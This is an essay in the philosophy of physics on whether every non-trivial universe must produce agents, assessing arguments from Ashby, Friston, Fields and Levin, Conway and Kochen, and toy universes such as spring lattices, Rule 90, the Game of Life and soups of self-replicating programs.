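Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of choices the observer must make. They start from the definition by Barandiaran and colleagues and argue that each part of it requires such a choice. A person with a stick can count as one system or as a person and a tool. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on the variables in the model, as Kenton and colleagues found. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal of outputting 20 degrees, so we need a principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as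 adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule does.

Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of a frame, and a proof, for later work. They are right that we have to make these choices, but their claim that the choices are arbitrary is a stronger one. The thermostat fails the test of changed consequences on its own and passes when the system includes its designers. Both results are facts, but about different systems. Similarly, a train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track. But physics has a rule for converting one velocity into the other, and nobody has found a similar rule for agency.

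Some parts of the definition also depend less on the observer than Abel and colleagues suggest. We can choose whether to study a bacterium or only its flagellum, but our choice doesn't determine whether the bacterium builds its own membrane, which is what Barandiaran and colleagues meant by individuality.

Frame-dependence does little to support the view that everything is an agent. If all frames are equally good, there is a frame in which the ball is an agent, but there may also be one in which a person isn't. If frames that predict more are better, treating the ball as an agent is justified only if assigning it a goal lets us predict something that we can't predict from Newton's law.

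### Must a goal make a measurable difference?

Tom Froese, Georgii Karelin and Takashi Ikegami want a goal to be more than a useful way to describe behaviour. In their example, a man called Sid climbs a hill because he wants to, but a process in his brain also triggered the climb. If that process is a sufficient cause, they ask, what does his wanting to climb contribute? *Making meaning matter with irruption theory* proposes a Participation Criterion: if a behaviour is directed at an end, measurement must in principle be able to distinguish it from behaviour that isn't. They add that the difference can't consist of a bodily process that already has a complete explanation.

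The first demand is reasonable, and neither the lectern nor the ball meets it. Our measurements of the ball would be the same whether or not it wanted to make its action stationary. The mouse on the ice can meet the demand, because a mouse that wants the cheese responds differently to a change in the ice than a mouse with a fixed habit.

The second demand is much harder to meet. Turning a thermostat's dial from 18 to 21 degrees measurably changes the room's temperature, but the wiring fully explains the change, so the setting would not count as an end with effects of its own. If neuroscientists could explain everything in Sid's brain, nothing in it would count either. Froese and colleagues accept this and conclude that no theory that treats living things as fully deterministic could satisfy the criterion. They suggest that the body's activity becomes less predictable when meaning affects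 behaviour, though they call the details speculative.

Unpredictability seems a poor sign of a goal, since the triangle that moved at random was maximally unpredictable. Sid's wanting and his brain process also may not be rival explanations of the climb. If the wanting is a pattern in the brain process, as Dennett's view suggests, both can explain the climb, just as a share order and the movements of someone's fingers can both explain a purchase. Anyone who accepts the second demand must also give up the inevitability claim for deterministic universes, because no goal in such a universe could have effects of its own, even if its inhabitants planned and built cities.

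## What arguments say that any universe with dynamics must produce agents?

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, thought that every deterministic universe would produce organisms. He made the argument in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), and it applies to any isolated system whose present state determines the next by laws that never change. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes the core of it. With a step from his book *Design for a Brain* added, it goes roughly like this:

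1. Systems in general go to equilibrium.
2. Most of a system's possible states are not equilibria, so it goes from many possible states to a few.
3. The few that remain are unusually good at resisting the changes that the laws bring about.
4. Whatever resists change in this way is an organism adapted to its environment.

The argument depends on many states leading to few. Suppose a universe has a million possible states, each with one successor. If the law assigns successors at random, about 370,000 states have no predecessor, so the universe can never enter them. In the long run it can be in only about 1,250 of the million. But if every state also has exactly one predecessor, all million states remain possible forever and the law selects none over the others.

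Frictionless mechanics is like the reversible law because it preserves volume in phase space, by Liouville's theorem. The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* that chaotic systems of this kind can wander over nearly all of their phase space without reaching an equilibrium. He still thinks Ashby's argument has merit, and would like to redo it with attractors in place of equilibria. Parts of a frictionless universe can settle by passing their disorder to the rest, but then the argument covers only universes with such parts.

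Ashby's argument also needs a very weak sense of "organism". A cup of coffee at room temperature resists disturbance, since it cools again if someone warms it. It passes the convergence test, but it doesn't maintain its own boundary. Shalizi quotes Ashby's idea that any deterministic system eventually evolves its "own sort of life and intelligence, possibly in the zero degree", but if a zero degree counts, no universe could be a counterexample.

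Ashby also considered richer organisms, including ones that reproduce and learn, but he expected them under certain conditions. For example, he expected learning where disturbances change between generations but stay the same within each one. In an earlier book, quoted in Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 1* (2019), he called the lifeless state an unstable equilibrium because a single self-amplifying process is enough to move a world out of it.

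Suppose a molecule makes 1.1 copies of itself, on average, before it breaks down. If the number of copies varies at random, a lineage that starts with one molecule dies out about 82% of the time, but a lineage that survives reaches a billion molecules in around 200 generations. If the average is 0.9, every lineage dies out. So Ashby is nearly right about worlds that keep producing molecules that average 1.1 copies. A world's chemistry determines whether such molecules are possible, and unchanging laws don't guarantee that they are.

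### Universes that return to where they started

Ashby's argument fails for universes that never lose a state, but a different argument applies to some of them. In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that if a system's possible states fill a finite volume of phase space, and its motion preserves volume, then from almost every starting state the system returns as close to that state as we like, infinitely often.

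We can see why by following the states in a small region of phase space that never return to it. The positions of this set after different numbers of steps can't overlap, because running two overlapping positions backwards would show that some of the states had returned to the region. These positions all have the same volume, and infinitely many of them have to fit into a finite space, so that volume must be zero.

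The theorem guarantees that such a universe will return to its starting state, but not that it will go through every arrangement of its matter, so it may never reach one that contains bacteria. Agents will therefore reappear in a universe that starts with them, but a universe that starts without them will produce them only if its dynamics lead from the starting state to one that contains some.

Conserved quantities can block that path. Suppose three balls of equal mass bounce without friction along a line between two walls. When two of them collide, they swap velocities, so if the balls start at 1, 2 and 3 m/s, one ball will always be moving at each of these speeds. The same total energy would allow one ball to move at 3.7 m/s while the others stood still, but the balls never reach that state. If the masses differ, collisions produce new speeds and the restriction disappears.

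With no such restriction, a universe may be ergodic, which here means that it spends time in every region of the states its energy allows, in proportion to the region's volume. If some of those regions contain agents, it will eventually have agents. This would take extremely long, since even 100 gas molecules all gather in the left half of their box in only one out of 10³⁰ arrangements, and a bacterium has billions of atoms. But the inevitability claim only requires that agents appear eventually. A bacterium that formed by chance would usually fall apart at once, so to pass the autonomy test it would have to appear with food around it, which is even less likely but still possible.

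Recurrence can support the claim that agents are inevitable in a large, bounded universe, if states with agents exist and are reachable. It gives no support in an unbounded universe, where, for example, two balls flying apart in empty space never come back.

### A simulated primordial soup

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argues that biological self-organisation is almost inevitable because boundaries form almost inevitably. If forces have a short range, distant things don't influence each other directly, so he concludes that whatever lies between them forms a Markov blanket. He also assumes that the system is ergodic, meaning that the share of time it spends in each state settles to a fixed value. He then derives that what is inside the boundary will appear to infer what lies outside and to maintain itself.

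To illustrate this, Friston simulated a soup of 128 particles. Each particle has a position and three "electrochemical" quantities that fluctuate chaotically, and particles less than one unit apart affect each other's chemistry. They repel each other strongly at close range and attract more weakly when their chemistry is synchronised. Friction slows them, and another force pulls them towards the centre. Friston also chose a third of the particles at random and stopped them from influencing the chemistry of the others.

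After 2,048 simulated seconds, he identified the eight most interconnected particles from the record of which particles had been close enough to interact. He counted these eight as the inside and worked out their blanket from the same record. Any network has eight most interconnected members, so finding them isn't evidence of self-organisation. The method also identifies a barrier to direct influence, and Biehl and colleagues later proved that such a barrier need not be a blanket in the statistical sense.

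Friston then tested whether the chemistry of the inside could predict the movements of the 82 particles beyond the blanket. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the outside movements reversed in time. Five particles scored higher than any in the reversed version. He gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.00052, but that is the probability of six or more. The probability of five or more is 0.0034, which is still small, though both figures treat the particles as independent when they interact. The analysis used the chemistry from up to 16 seconds after each moment as well as before it, so it shows a correlation rather than a forecast.

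In a last test, Friston stopped the particles inside the cluster, or those in one part of its blanket, from influencing their neighbours' chemistry. In each case the cluster broke up within 512 seconds. He takes this as evidence that the cluster had been maintaining itself. But the particles attract each other only when their chemistry is synchronized, so blocking the chemical influence weakens the force that holds them together. The cluster could have broken up for that reason even if it had not been maintaining itself.

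The cluster doesn't build anything either, since the same 128 particles exist throughout. In *A Tale of Two Principles*, Guénin–Carlut (2026) argues that no fixed set of observable quantities can describe how organisms reconstruct themselves, an objection similar to Nave's about tadpoles.

The biggest gap in Friston's argument, which he acknowledges, is that it starts from an ergodic system with a Markov blanket and doesn't address what conditions are necessary for one to emerge. Most settings of his simulation reached a steady state, but some produced a thin gas whose particles seldom met, and others produced violent bursts that never settled. He also denies that a candle flame has a Markov blanket, because gas molecules leaving its surface destroy any pattern almost instantly. By that standard, a universe in which every pattern was as short-lived as those on a flame's surface would have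 dynamics but no agents.

### Counting everything that persists

In *Life, its origin, and its distribution*, Fields and Levin (2025) hold that all complex systems that persist through time are Bayesian agents, and that there is no sharp boundary between living and non-living systems. They expect intelligent life throughout the universe, most of it nothing like us, and suggest that we haven't noticed it because we are bad at recognising unfamiliar minds.

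One argument starts by dividing an isolated universe into a system and everything else. If both sides are large enough to have internal states, and interact weakly enough to stay distinct, each is described as an agent that predicts the other. Any such division therefore yields two agents. The same work also offers a more radical reading, in which every observer has exactly one other intelligence to detect, its entire environment.

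The claim that any universe with dynamics must produce agents follows largely from how Fields and Levin define "agent". They use the word for every physical system that stays distinct from its environment over some period of interest, which would include a pebble. They acknowledge that this is broader than some other uses.

Elsewhere, the paper uses Levin's stricter test of usefulness, and says that treating large-scale patterns in the Solar System as communication fails it. But if usefulness determines whether a system is an agent, we have to experiment on each kind of system, and no general theorem can prove in advance that they are all agents.

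In an interview with Thought Economics, Levin repeats his argument for a continuum of cognition. But he also says that in some very simple mechanisms, which are incapable even of homeostasis, "nothing knows anything". A universe could presumably consist only of such mechanisms.

### The Conway–Kochen theorem

Fields and Levin also rely on a theorem in quantum physics by the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen. In Hbar Journal's *The Physics of Free Will*, Fields sums up the theorem's original version as "If anything has free will, everything does."

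The theorem concerns spin-1 particles. A physicist can measure the square of such a particle's spin along any direction, and the result is always 0 or 1. Along three perpendicular directions, the results are always two 1s and a 0. In *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, Conway and Kochen (2008) use a set of 33 directions to show that the particle cannot already have a value for every direction before anyone measures it, because any way of assigning 0s and 1s to those 33 directions breaks this rule somewhere.

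In *The Free Will Theorem* (2006), Conway and Kochen use a pair of "twinned" particles to rule out the possibility that the result for one direction depends on which other directions the physicist measures with it. Twinned particles always give the same result when measured along the same direction. Conway and Kochen imagine that an experimenter on Earth measures three perpendicular directions on one particle, and another on Mars measures a single direction on its twin. The measurements happen so close together in time that no signal could pass between them.

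Suppose the past determines how the particle on Mars responds. Its response can't depend on what the experimenter on Earth chooses to measure, so the past must fix a result for each of the 33 directions. The particle on Earth has to match these results whichever three perpendicular directions its experimenter picks. Every perpendicular set would then have two 1s and a 0, which is impossible.

This proof requires a result for every direction because the experimenter on Mars could have chosen any of them. If the past also determined that choice, the particle would need a result only for the direction measured, and the contradiction would disappear. So the theorem assumes that the experimenters' choices are free, meaning that they are not a function of the past, and concludes that the particles' responses are free in the same sense.

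Fields and Levin say that the strong version replaces this "if – then" with something stronger. But one of its axioms still states that each experimenter can choose freely, and Conway and Kochen accept that determinism is formally consistent. A computer program could make the choices instead, though they admit that a determinist could say the choice of program was fixed from the beginning of time. Their 2006 paper includes a variant that doesn't mention free choice but applies only to theories that allow arbitrary initial conditions. *On the Free Will Theorem* (2022) presents a proof in which a key step doesn't use choice or free will, but the proof's conclusion is still about 40 possible experiments on a particle, of which the experimenter performs one.

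Even if the theorem needed no such assumption, being undetermined by the past is not enough for agency. Conway and Kochen illustrate their idea of freedom with a toy universe of hexagons, each with the value 0 or 1. One free choice a day determines the values of all the hexagons that an experimenter could reach that day. This universe has some free will by their definition, but they note that a reader could make the daily choice by tossing a coin, which has no target, no model of the future and no boundary to maintain.

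Conway and Kochen argue that the freedom of particles is not mere randomness, because twinned particles give matching results. They call the particles "semi-free" and say that the pair makes its decision jointly. This makes it harder to treat each particle as an agent, and matching results don't give the pair goals, just as two coins that always matched would have no more goals than one coin. Conway and Kochen also find it natural to suppose that this freedom ultimately explains our own, but say that nobody yet understands the connection.

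The theorem gives even less support to the claim that agents are inevitable. It depends on two predictions of quantum mechanics and one consequence of relativity, so it doesn't apply to universes with other laws. It also assumes that experimenters choose freely, which would be a strange premise in an argument that agents must exist. Fields himself says in the interview that the cell is the smallest thing we know of that seems to keep itself going.

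### Driven matter and the path to intelligence

The physicist Jeremy England gives a reason to expect more than stable lumps when matter has a steady supply of energy. In his account of dissipation-driven adaptation, developed in the 2010s, an energy source such as light pushes a group of particles over a barrier into a new arrangement. The energy then escapes as heat, which makes it hard for the particles to go back. Over time, they tend to end up in arrangements they reached by absorbing and dissipating a lot of energy, and these can look adapted to the source.

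This requires a lasting source of energy, which a universe at a uniform temperature doesn't have. It also doesn't imply that the resulting arrangements are agents, since a layer of soot absorbs sunlight very well without being one. England has separately calculated the minimum entropy a self-copying system must produce, but this doesn't imply that anything will ever copy itself.

Edge's *The Principle of Least Action* suggests that the universe went through a long period of stellar, planetary and biological evolution because this was the path to intelligent life that required the least mechanical action. On this view, creating intelligence directly from nothing would take far more.

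But the least-action principle compares paths between the same two end points. It might explain how a universe gets from the Big Bang to a state with intelligent life, but not why it ends up there. The essay also assumes that the action is always a minimum, which is false even for a mass on a spring. And it admits that universes without intelligent life might need even less action, though nobody would be there to wonder about them. The absence of observers explains why we don't find ourselves in such a universe, but the essay still allows that one could exist, so it gives no support to the inevitability claim.

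### What counts as a non-trivial universe?

The claim that agents are inevitable covers only "non-trivial" universes, and a defender could use that word to dismiss any counterexample. If a critic points to the universe of three balls on a line, the defender might answer that it is trivial because it is too simple to produce agents. But if "non-trivial" means rich enough to produce agents, the claim becomes that every universe rich enough to produce agents does so.

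The claim that any universe able to produce agents will produce them has some content, because a universe might be able to produce agents and never do so. But we would have to find out whether a universe can produce agents before we knew whether the claim applied to it, and we were supposed to learn that from the claim.

A useful definition shouldn't mention agents, goals or life. If a universe is a set of laws together with a starting state, we could call it non-trivial when it meets two conditions:

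- It has many parts, say at least a thousand, and we can't redescribe it as small groups that evolve independently of each other.
- It never settles into a fixed state or a short cycle. (A universe with finitely many states must repeat eventually, so its cycle only has to be far longer than its number of parts.)

| Universe | Many parts that we can't separate | Never settles or soon repeats | Non-trivial |
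|---|---|---|---|
| Two particles circling each other | No | No | No |
| A thousand balls of equal mass bouncing along a line at unrelated speeds | No | Yes | No |
| A thousand touching blocks of metal that cool to the same temperature | Yes | No | No |
| A thousand balls of different masses bouncing around in a box | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The balls on a line fail the first condition because equal balls that swap velocities move exactly as if they had passed through each other, so we can describe each velocity separately. In the box, collisions keep mixing the speeds, so we can't describe them separately.

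The definition favors those who argue that agents are inevitable, because it excludes the easiest counterexamples. Anyone who thinks a box of bouncing balls is still too simple could add a condition, such as the formation of lasting structures, but they would have to do so before checking which universes contain agents.

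## Can a universe with laws of motion lack agents?

Refuting the inevitability claim requires describing an entire universe without agents. Toy universes are the easiest to check, because we can write down all of their laws. Nothing exists outside a universe to push its contents, so we test for convergence here by comparing two histories that start slightly differently and checking whether the difference disappears.

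### Universes that obey least action

Suppose a universe contains a million particles that never affect each other. Its Lagrangian is the total kinetic energy, so each particle moves in a straight line at a constant speed. If one particle started 1 m/s faster, it would be 3.6 km farther along after an hour, and the gap would keep growing. Without interactions, nothing in this universe can carry information about anything else or form a boundary.

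Two bodies in orbit do affect each other, but like the planet struck by an asteroid, they pass only the description test.

A lattice of ideal springs is more promising, because it can have any number of parts and all of them are connected. Take a ring of N equal masses m, with a spring of stiffness K between each pair of neighbours. If qₙ is the displacement of mass n, then

m q̈ₙ = K(qₙ₊₁ − 2qₙ + qₙ₋₁)

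This law is linear, so adding two possible motions gives another possible motion. Every motion of the ring is a sum of modes, which are waves that fit around the ring a whole number of times. A mode with j wavelengths around the ring has the angular frequency 2√(K/m) sin(πj/N) and keeps its initial energy forever. Two pulses that meet pass through each other unchanged.

This makes it hard to build anything that decides. An AND gate gives an output only when both of its inputs arrive. In the lattice, the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each, so if neither input moves the output mass by itself, both together don't move it either. Engineers do design linear controllers, and some keep a running estimate of a hidden quantity. But their output is a fixed weighted sum of their inputs, which hardly counts as selecting an action.

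All three universes are trivial by the earlier definition, so none is a counterexample to the inevitability claim. Two bodies are too few, and the free particles and the modes evolve independently.

The thousand balls of different masses bouncing in a box are non-trivial by that definition, and they have an ordinary action if we treat each collision as a brief, strong repulsion. Nothing attracts the balls to each other, so in a roomy box any cluster flies apart after a few collisions. Some balls could briefly act as a logic gate, since one ball may reach a certain place only if another doesn't get in its way, but no group lasts long enough to maintain a boundary. The box is therefore a good candidate for a non-trivial universe that never contains an agent by the autonomy test, though this argument is not a proof.

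### A spring lattice with friction

A small change lets part of a spring lattice pass the convergence test. In Rubin's model, a heavy particle of mass M sits between two chains of light masses and springs, each of which goes on forever. *Quantum mechanical response to a driven Caldeira-Leggett bath* (2018) gives the total energy as

H = p²/2M + V(q) + the energy of the two chains

Here q and p are the position and momentum of the heavy particle. V is a potential that can hold the particle in place, such as that of a weak spring attached to it and fixed at the other end.

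When the heavy particle moves slowly, it sends waves along the chains, and they never come back. The nearest light mass on each side lags behind it by a time √(m/K), so each chain pulls back with a force of √(Km) times the particle's velocity. Its motion is therefore approximately

M q̈ = −V′(q) − 2√(Km) q̇

This is the equation of a damped oscillator, although every part of the system is an ideal spring or a mass. *Quantum Brownian Motion* (2020) attributes the apparent dissipation to energy flowing into the chain's infinitely many degrees of freedom.

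Suppose the heavy particle has a mass of 1 kg and a fixed spring that gives it a 2-second period. If the light masses are 2.5 g each and their springs have a stiffness of 25 N/m, then the friction rate is 0.5 per second and the particle's swings shrink as fast as the damped pendulum's.

Unlike ordinary friction, the force on the particle also depends on its past motion, and this dependence fades slowly. According to *Study of Classical and Quantum Open Systems* (2010), the dependence lasts only a short time when the chain's own frequency is high. The friction also needs an infinite chain. If each chain stopped at a wall after 1,000 masses, the first waves would return after about 20 seconds and set the particle moving again.

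The heavy particle thus passes the convergence test in a universe made only of springs, much as a marble does in a bowl. But a linear universe can't store a bit in two stable states. If A and B are both resting states, linearity makes every mixture of them, such as 70% of A and 30% of B, a resting state too. These mixtures form a continuous line from A to B, so nothing brings the system back after a slight push along it.

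A light switch can store a bit because it has no stable position halfway. Giving V two valleys with a hill between them would let the heavy particle store a bit in the same way, since it would settle in one valley and stay there after small knocks. But the force on the particle would no longer be proportional to its displacement, so the universe would no longer be linear.

### A universe that copies everything

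Linearity is just as restrictive in universes without mass or energy. Rule 90 is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that all change together in steps according to a fixed rule. Its cells form a row, and each is 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Adding two possible histories cell by cell, counting 1 + 1 as 0, gives another possible history.

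Flipping one cell therefore changes the same set of later cells, whatever else is in the row. On an endless row, this change never dies out. So no pattern in Rule 90 can repair damage, pass the convergence test, or maintain a boundary against disturbances. Rule 90 can't contain an AND gate either, for the same reason the lattice can't.

Yet every finite pattern in Rule 90 makes copies of itself. If a row contains only a pattern 100 cells wide, after 64 steps it contains two exact copies of that pattern, 128 cells apart. After 192 steps it contains four. The same happens with a picture, a sentence in binary or a random string, because the copying results from the law alone, whatever the pattern contains.

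### The Game of Life

John Conway, who proved the free will theorem with Simon Kochen, also invented the Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton. Its cells form a grid. A cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise turns off.

The law is irreversible because an empty grid and a grid with one active cell both lead to an empty grid. Laws derived from an ordinary Lagrangian determine the past as fully as the future, so this law cannot be derived from one.

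The law isn't linear either, because the effect of one cell depends on what its neighbours contain. This makes it possible to build machines. In *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century of the Game of Life*, Wolfram describes the clocks, wires and logic gates that people have built in Life. Life can contain a universal computer, and its patterns can also build other patterns. In 2010 Andrew Wade published Gemini, a pattern that travels by building a copy of itself and dismantling the original.

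With enough space, a computer in Life could run a chess program, which would pass the model test as it does on our computers. It could also run a program that passes the convergence test by keeping a number near a set value however the inputs vary. Neither program needs a universe with a least-action principle.

It is less clear that anything in Life passes the autonomy test. The most studied candidate is the glider, a pattern of five "on" cells that re-forms every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Gliders can form without a designer. Beer, in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, studies how their density changes over time on a grid that starts in a random state.

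Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, uses the ideas of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. They regard a living thing as a network of processes that keeps producing itself, and they call the set of interactions it can survive its cognitive domain. Beer counts the "off" cells that border a glider as part of it, because it needs them to re-form. Another 24 cells surround these, so there are 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible immediate surroundings. He tried all of them on each of the glider's two basic shapes:

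| Shape | Surroundings it survives for one step | Share that destroy it |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 72,440 | 99.57% |
| Rocket | 22,496 | 99.87% |

The surroundings that the glider survives fall into six classes, according to whether it carries on as before or changes shape or direction. Beer then let the surroundings evolve by the rules of Life in an otherwise empty grid. The wedge survived the first step in 72,440 cases, but lasted beyond ten steps in only 2,241 of them.

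Beer acknowledges that this use of "cognitive" is controversial and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral. The neutral term seems better because a glider fails both the convergence test and the model test. After it has turned, it doesn't turn back towards where it was going, and it doesn't predict anything.

The case for the glider's autonomy is stronger. In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul trace a network of 352 processes in the glider, nearly all of which help to enable others, and use it to work out which surroundings the glider can survive. But the glider can't sense a second ring of cells that helps determine whether it survives. Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul also admit that the result depends partly on the observer, who has to decide whether a glider that breaks up and immediately re-forms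 has survived.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote *Defining Agency*, objects that a system has no sense of better or worse if it merely persists or disintegrates. Beer replies that a non-fatal disturbance leaves the glider in a particular state, which affects what it can survive next. That is true, but the glider does nothing to reach a safer state. It might meet the condition of individuality in *Defining Agency*, but it doesn't regulate its exchanges with its surroundings.

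### Could a small pattern take over the grid?

Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, considers a much larger pattern on a grid of 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. A designer chooses the contents of a corner measuring 10²⁰ by 10²⁰, far less than a trillionth of the grid, and the other cells start in random states. Flint asks whether the designer could choose a pattern for the corner that would make the whole grid look like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps.

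No pattern can succeed every time. As Richard Kennaway pointed out to Flint, the opposite corner might contain the same pattern rotated by 180 degrees, with the rest of the grid empty. The grid would then always look the same upside down, so it could never become a smiley face. Flint therefore requires success for only 99% of the random starts.

Flint suggests that one solution would be an artificial intelligence built from cells, with sensors, hypotheses and a goal. His "AI hypothesis" is that any small pattern with this kind of control over a much larger region works by recognisable perception, cognition and action.

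The hypothesis is still a conjecture, and so is the claim that such a pattern is possible. Most patterns in Life stop working if a single stray cell hits them. Commenters on the essay expect the random region to settle quickly into "ash", a scatter of small patterns that stay still or blink. At the time, nobody had shown that a machine could clear a path through the ash, but Dave Greene, who follows work on the problem, later reported that this looked much more likely.

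A machine that can clear the ash could still count against the hypothesis. The ash is much the same everywhere, so one fixed routine might clear the whole grid without learning or planning anything. Vika and Kumar take up a more modest task in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*. They define robustness and retargetability for patterns in Life, which lets us apply something like the convergence test to individual patterns.

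Flint's designer puts the machine in the corner, but it could also appear by chance. If each cell is on or off with equal probability, a particular pattern of n cells appears at a given place with probability 1/2ⁿ. A grid of 10⁶⁰ cells should contain any particular pattern of up to about 14 by 14 cells. A 1,000 by 1,000 pattern would need a grid of around 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ cells.

On an infinite random grid, every finite pattern almost certainly appears somewhere, with as much empty space around it as we like. So if any pattern in Life is an agent, an infinite random grid contains agents. This is a good argument for the inevitability claim, but only for random, infinite grids, because a grid that starts with a single glider will never contain anything else.

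### Soups of random programs

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether replicators would develop from random programs that rewrite one another. They started with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programming language has only ten instructions, which move two pointers, change or copy a byte, or form loops.

In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair into one program of 128 bytes, runs it and splits it in two again. The instructions and the data share the same bytes, so a program can overwrite itself and its partner. No score rewards any particular kind of program.

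When copies of one program fill the soup, a computer can compress it much further, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used compression to detect a takeover by replicators. They made 1,000 runs of each of these versions:

| Version | Length in epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a few random mutations | 16,000 | 40% |
| No mutations and a fixed order of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
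| Standard, but short | 128 | 0.3% |
| Short, with one hand-written replicator added | 128 | 22% |

The last two rows suggest that few soups contain a replicator from the start. If a replicator takes over within 128 epochs about a fifth of the time, and takeovers occurred in 0.3% of short runs, then at most 1.4% of soups began with one. Since takeovers also happened without mutations, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

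A later study, with two of the same authors, casts doubt on this explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested programs directly for self-replication, so they could record when the first replicator appeared, even if it never spread. They then compared the soup with simply generating random programs:

| Source of programs | Programs tested per replicator |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
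| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Having the number 64 helps because the copy has to go exactly 64 bytes further along. With both adjustments, random sampling needs about 53 times fewer programs than the soup does. The soup did better than unadjusted sampling, and the researchers chose the adjustments knowing what a replicator needs, so the comparison is a little unfair to the soup. But it shows that interaction isn't an especially powerful way to find replicators in this language, although replicators still need interaction to spread.

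Random search had worked before. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza found self-replicating programs this way in another language, Lisp.

Whether replicators appear depends heavily on the instruction set. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a version of the language Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. None arose in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result isn't positive. SUBLEQ can compute anything that other languages can, but the shortest replicator the researchers could write in it was 60 bytes long.

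They then designed a variant of SUBLEQ with a replicator of only 25 bytes. No replicators appeared in that variant either, even after billions of executions, although they often took over when the researchers inserted one. The probability that 25 random bytes match this replicator is about 1 in 10⁶⁰, though others may exist. SUBLEQ shows that a universe can allow both computation and replicators and still go without replicators for a very long time. It doesn't refute the claim that replicators appear sooner or later, because with mutations the soup would eventually produce one.

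### Why a replicator is not yet an agent

*Computational Life* treats a takeover by replicators as the point where life begins. But a replicator in the soup does much less than a bacterium. It copies itself the same way whatever its partner contains, so it has no model of its partner. About half the time the partner runs first and may destroy the replicator, which does nothing to prevent this. The experimenters' procedure keeps the programs separate and supplies the computing that runs them.

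Antikythera's *Origins* contrasts a seed crystal, which "reproduces" by serving as a template, with a machine that John von Neumann imagined in 1951. The machine would paddle around a reservoir, collect floating parts and assemble another machine like itself. The programs in the soup are more like the crystal than the machine.

A soup full of replicators may pass the convergence test as a population, since copies would probably replace any programs we erased. Agents could also evolve from replicators. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that when they used the instructions of a real microprocessor, the Z80, more robust replicators displaced the early ones, and several kinds sometimes coexisted. But they don't report any program that predicts the results of its actions or repairs itself.

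| Universe | Ordinary action | Convergence | Model | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles that never interact | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Two bodies in orbit | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Finite ring of springs | Yes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Heavy particle in an infinite chain | Yes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Balls of different masses in a box | Yes | Fails | Briefly, at most | Fails, probably |
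| Rule 90 | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Game of Life | No | Passes | Passes | Unknown |
| Soup of programs | No | Passes, as a population | None seen | None seen |

In these universes, least action is not sufficient for agency by any of the stricter tests, except that the heavy particle passes the convergence test. It is also not necessary for passing the convergence and model tests, because a computer in the Game of Life can run programs that pass both. A Life computer could simulate a bacterium that maintains a simulated membrane, but this would pass the autonomy test only if a simulated boundary counts.

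### What if the description test is enough?

A defender can reply that all of these universes contain agents, because everything in them passes the description test. Even Rule 90, Life and the soup without mutations pass, since their histories minimise a count of rule violations.

This reply preserves both the universal claim and the inevitability claim, but makes them unrelated to least action. No universe could be a counterexample, because we can count violations of whatever rules a critic invents. We would also need another word for what distinguishes a chess program from a drifting particle.

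A defender could avoid these problems by accepting only ordinary Lagrangians. But that restriction would imply that a universe of particles that never meet contains a million agents, and that a chess program running in the Game of Life is not an agent.

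## Would minimal agency in physics bring mind or moral standing with it?

If Levin is right that a bowling ball has a tiny goal, we might wonder whether the ball feels anything and whether frustrating its goal would be wrong. Getting from the least-action principle to a moral claim takes three steps, each of which needs its own premise.

| Step | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| From following a variational principle to having goals | What a system's motion makes stationary, or where the system tends to end up, is what it aims at |
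| From having goals to having experiences | Pursuing a goal always feels like something |
| From having experiences to having interests that count morally | Some of those experiences are good or bad for the system |

The first premise can enter through a choice of words. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, studies things that return to a steady state after a disturbance, and says they look as if they are moving towards "preferred" states. The "preferred" states are only the probable ones, as with the stone that "prefers" to be wet.

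The other two premises are also open to doubt. A thermostat has a target by the convergence test, yet few people think it feels cold. And a creature could presumably see a patch of grey without liking or disliking it. Someone could hold instead that frustrating a goal is bad even without experience, but that would imply that opening a window in winter slightly wrongs the thermostat.

### One system, two descriptions

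The free energy principle assigns beliefs to anything with a Markov blanket, so it might seem to supply the second step. Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020) examine this possibility in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, but by "sentience" they mean only responsiveness to sensory states, so a mercury thermometer is sentient in their sense.

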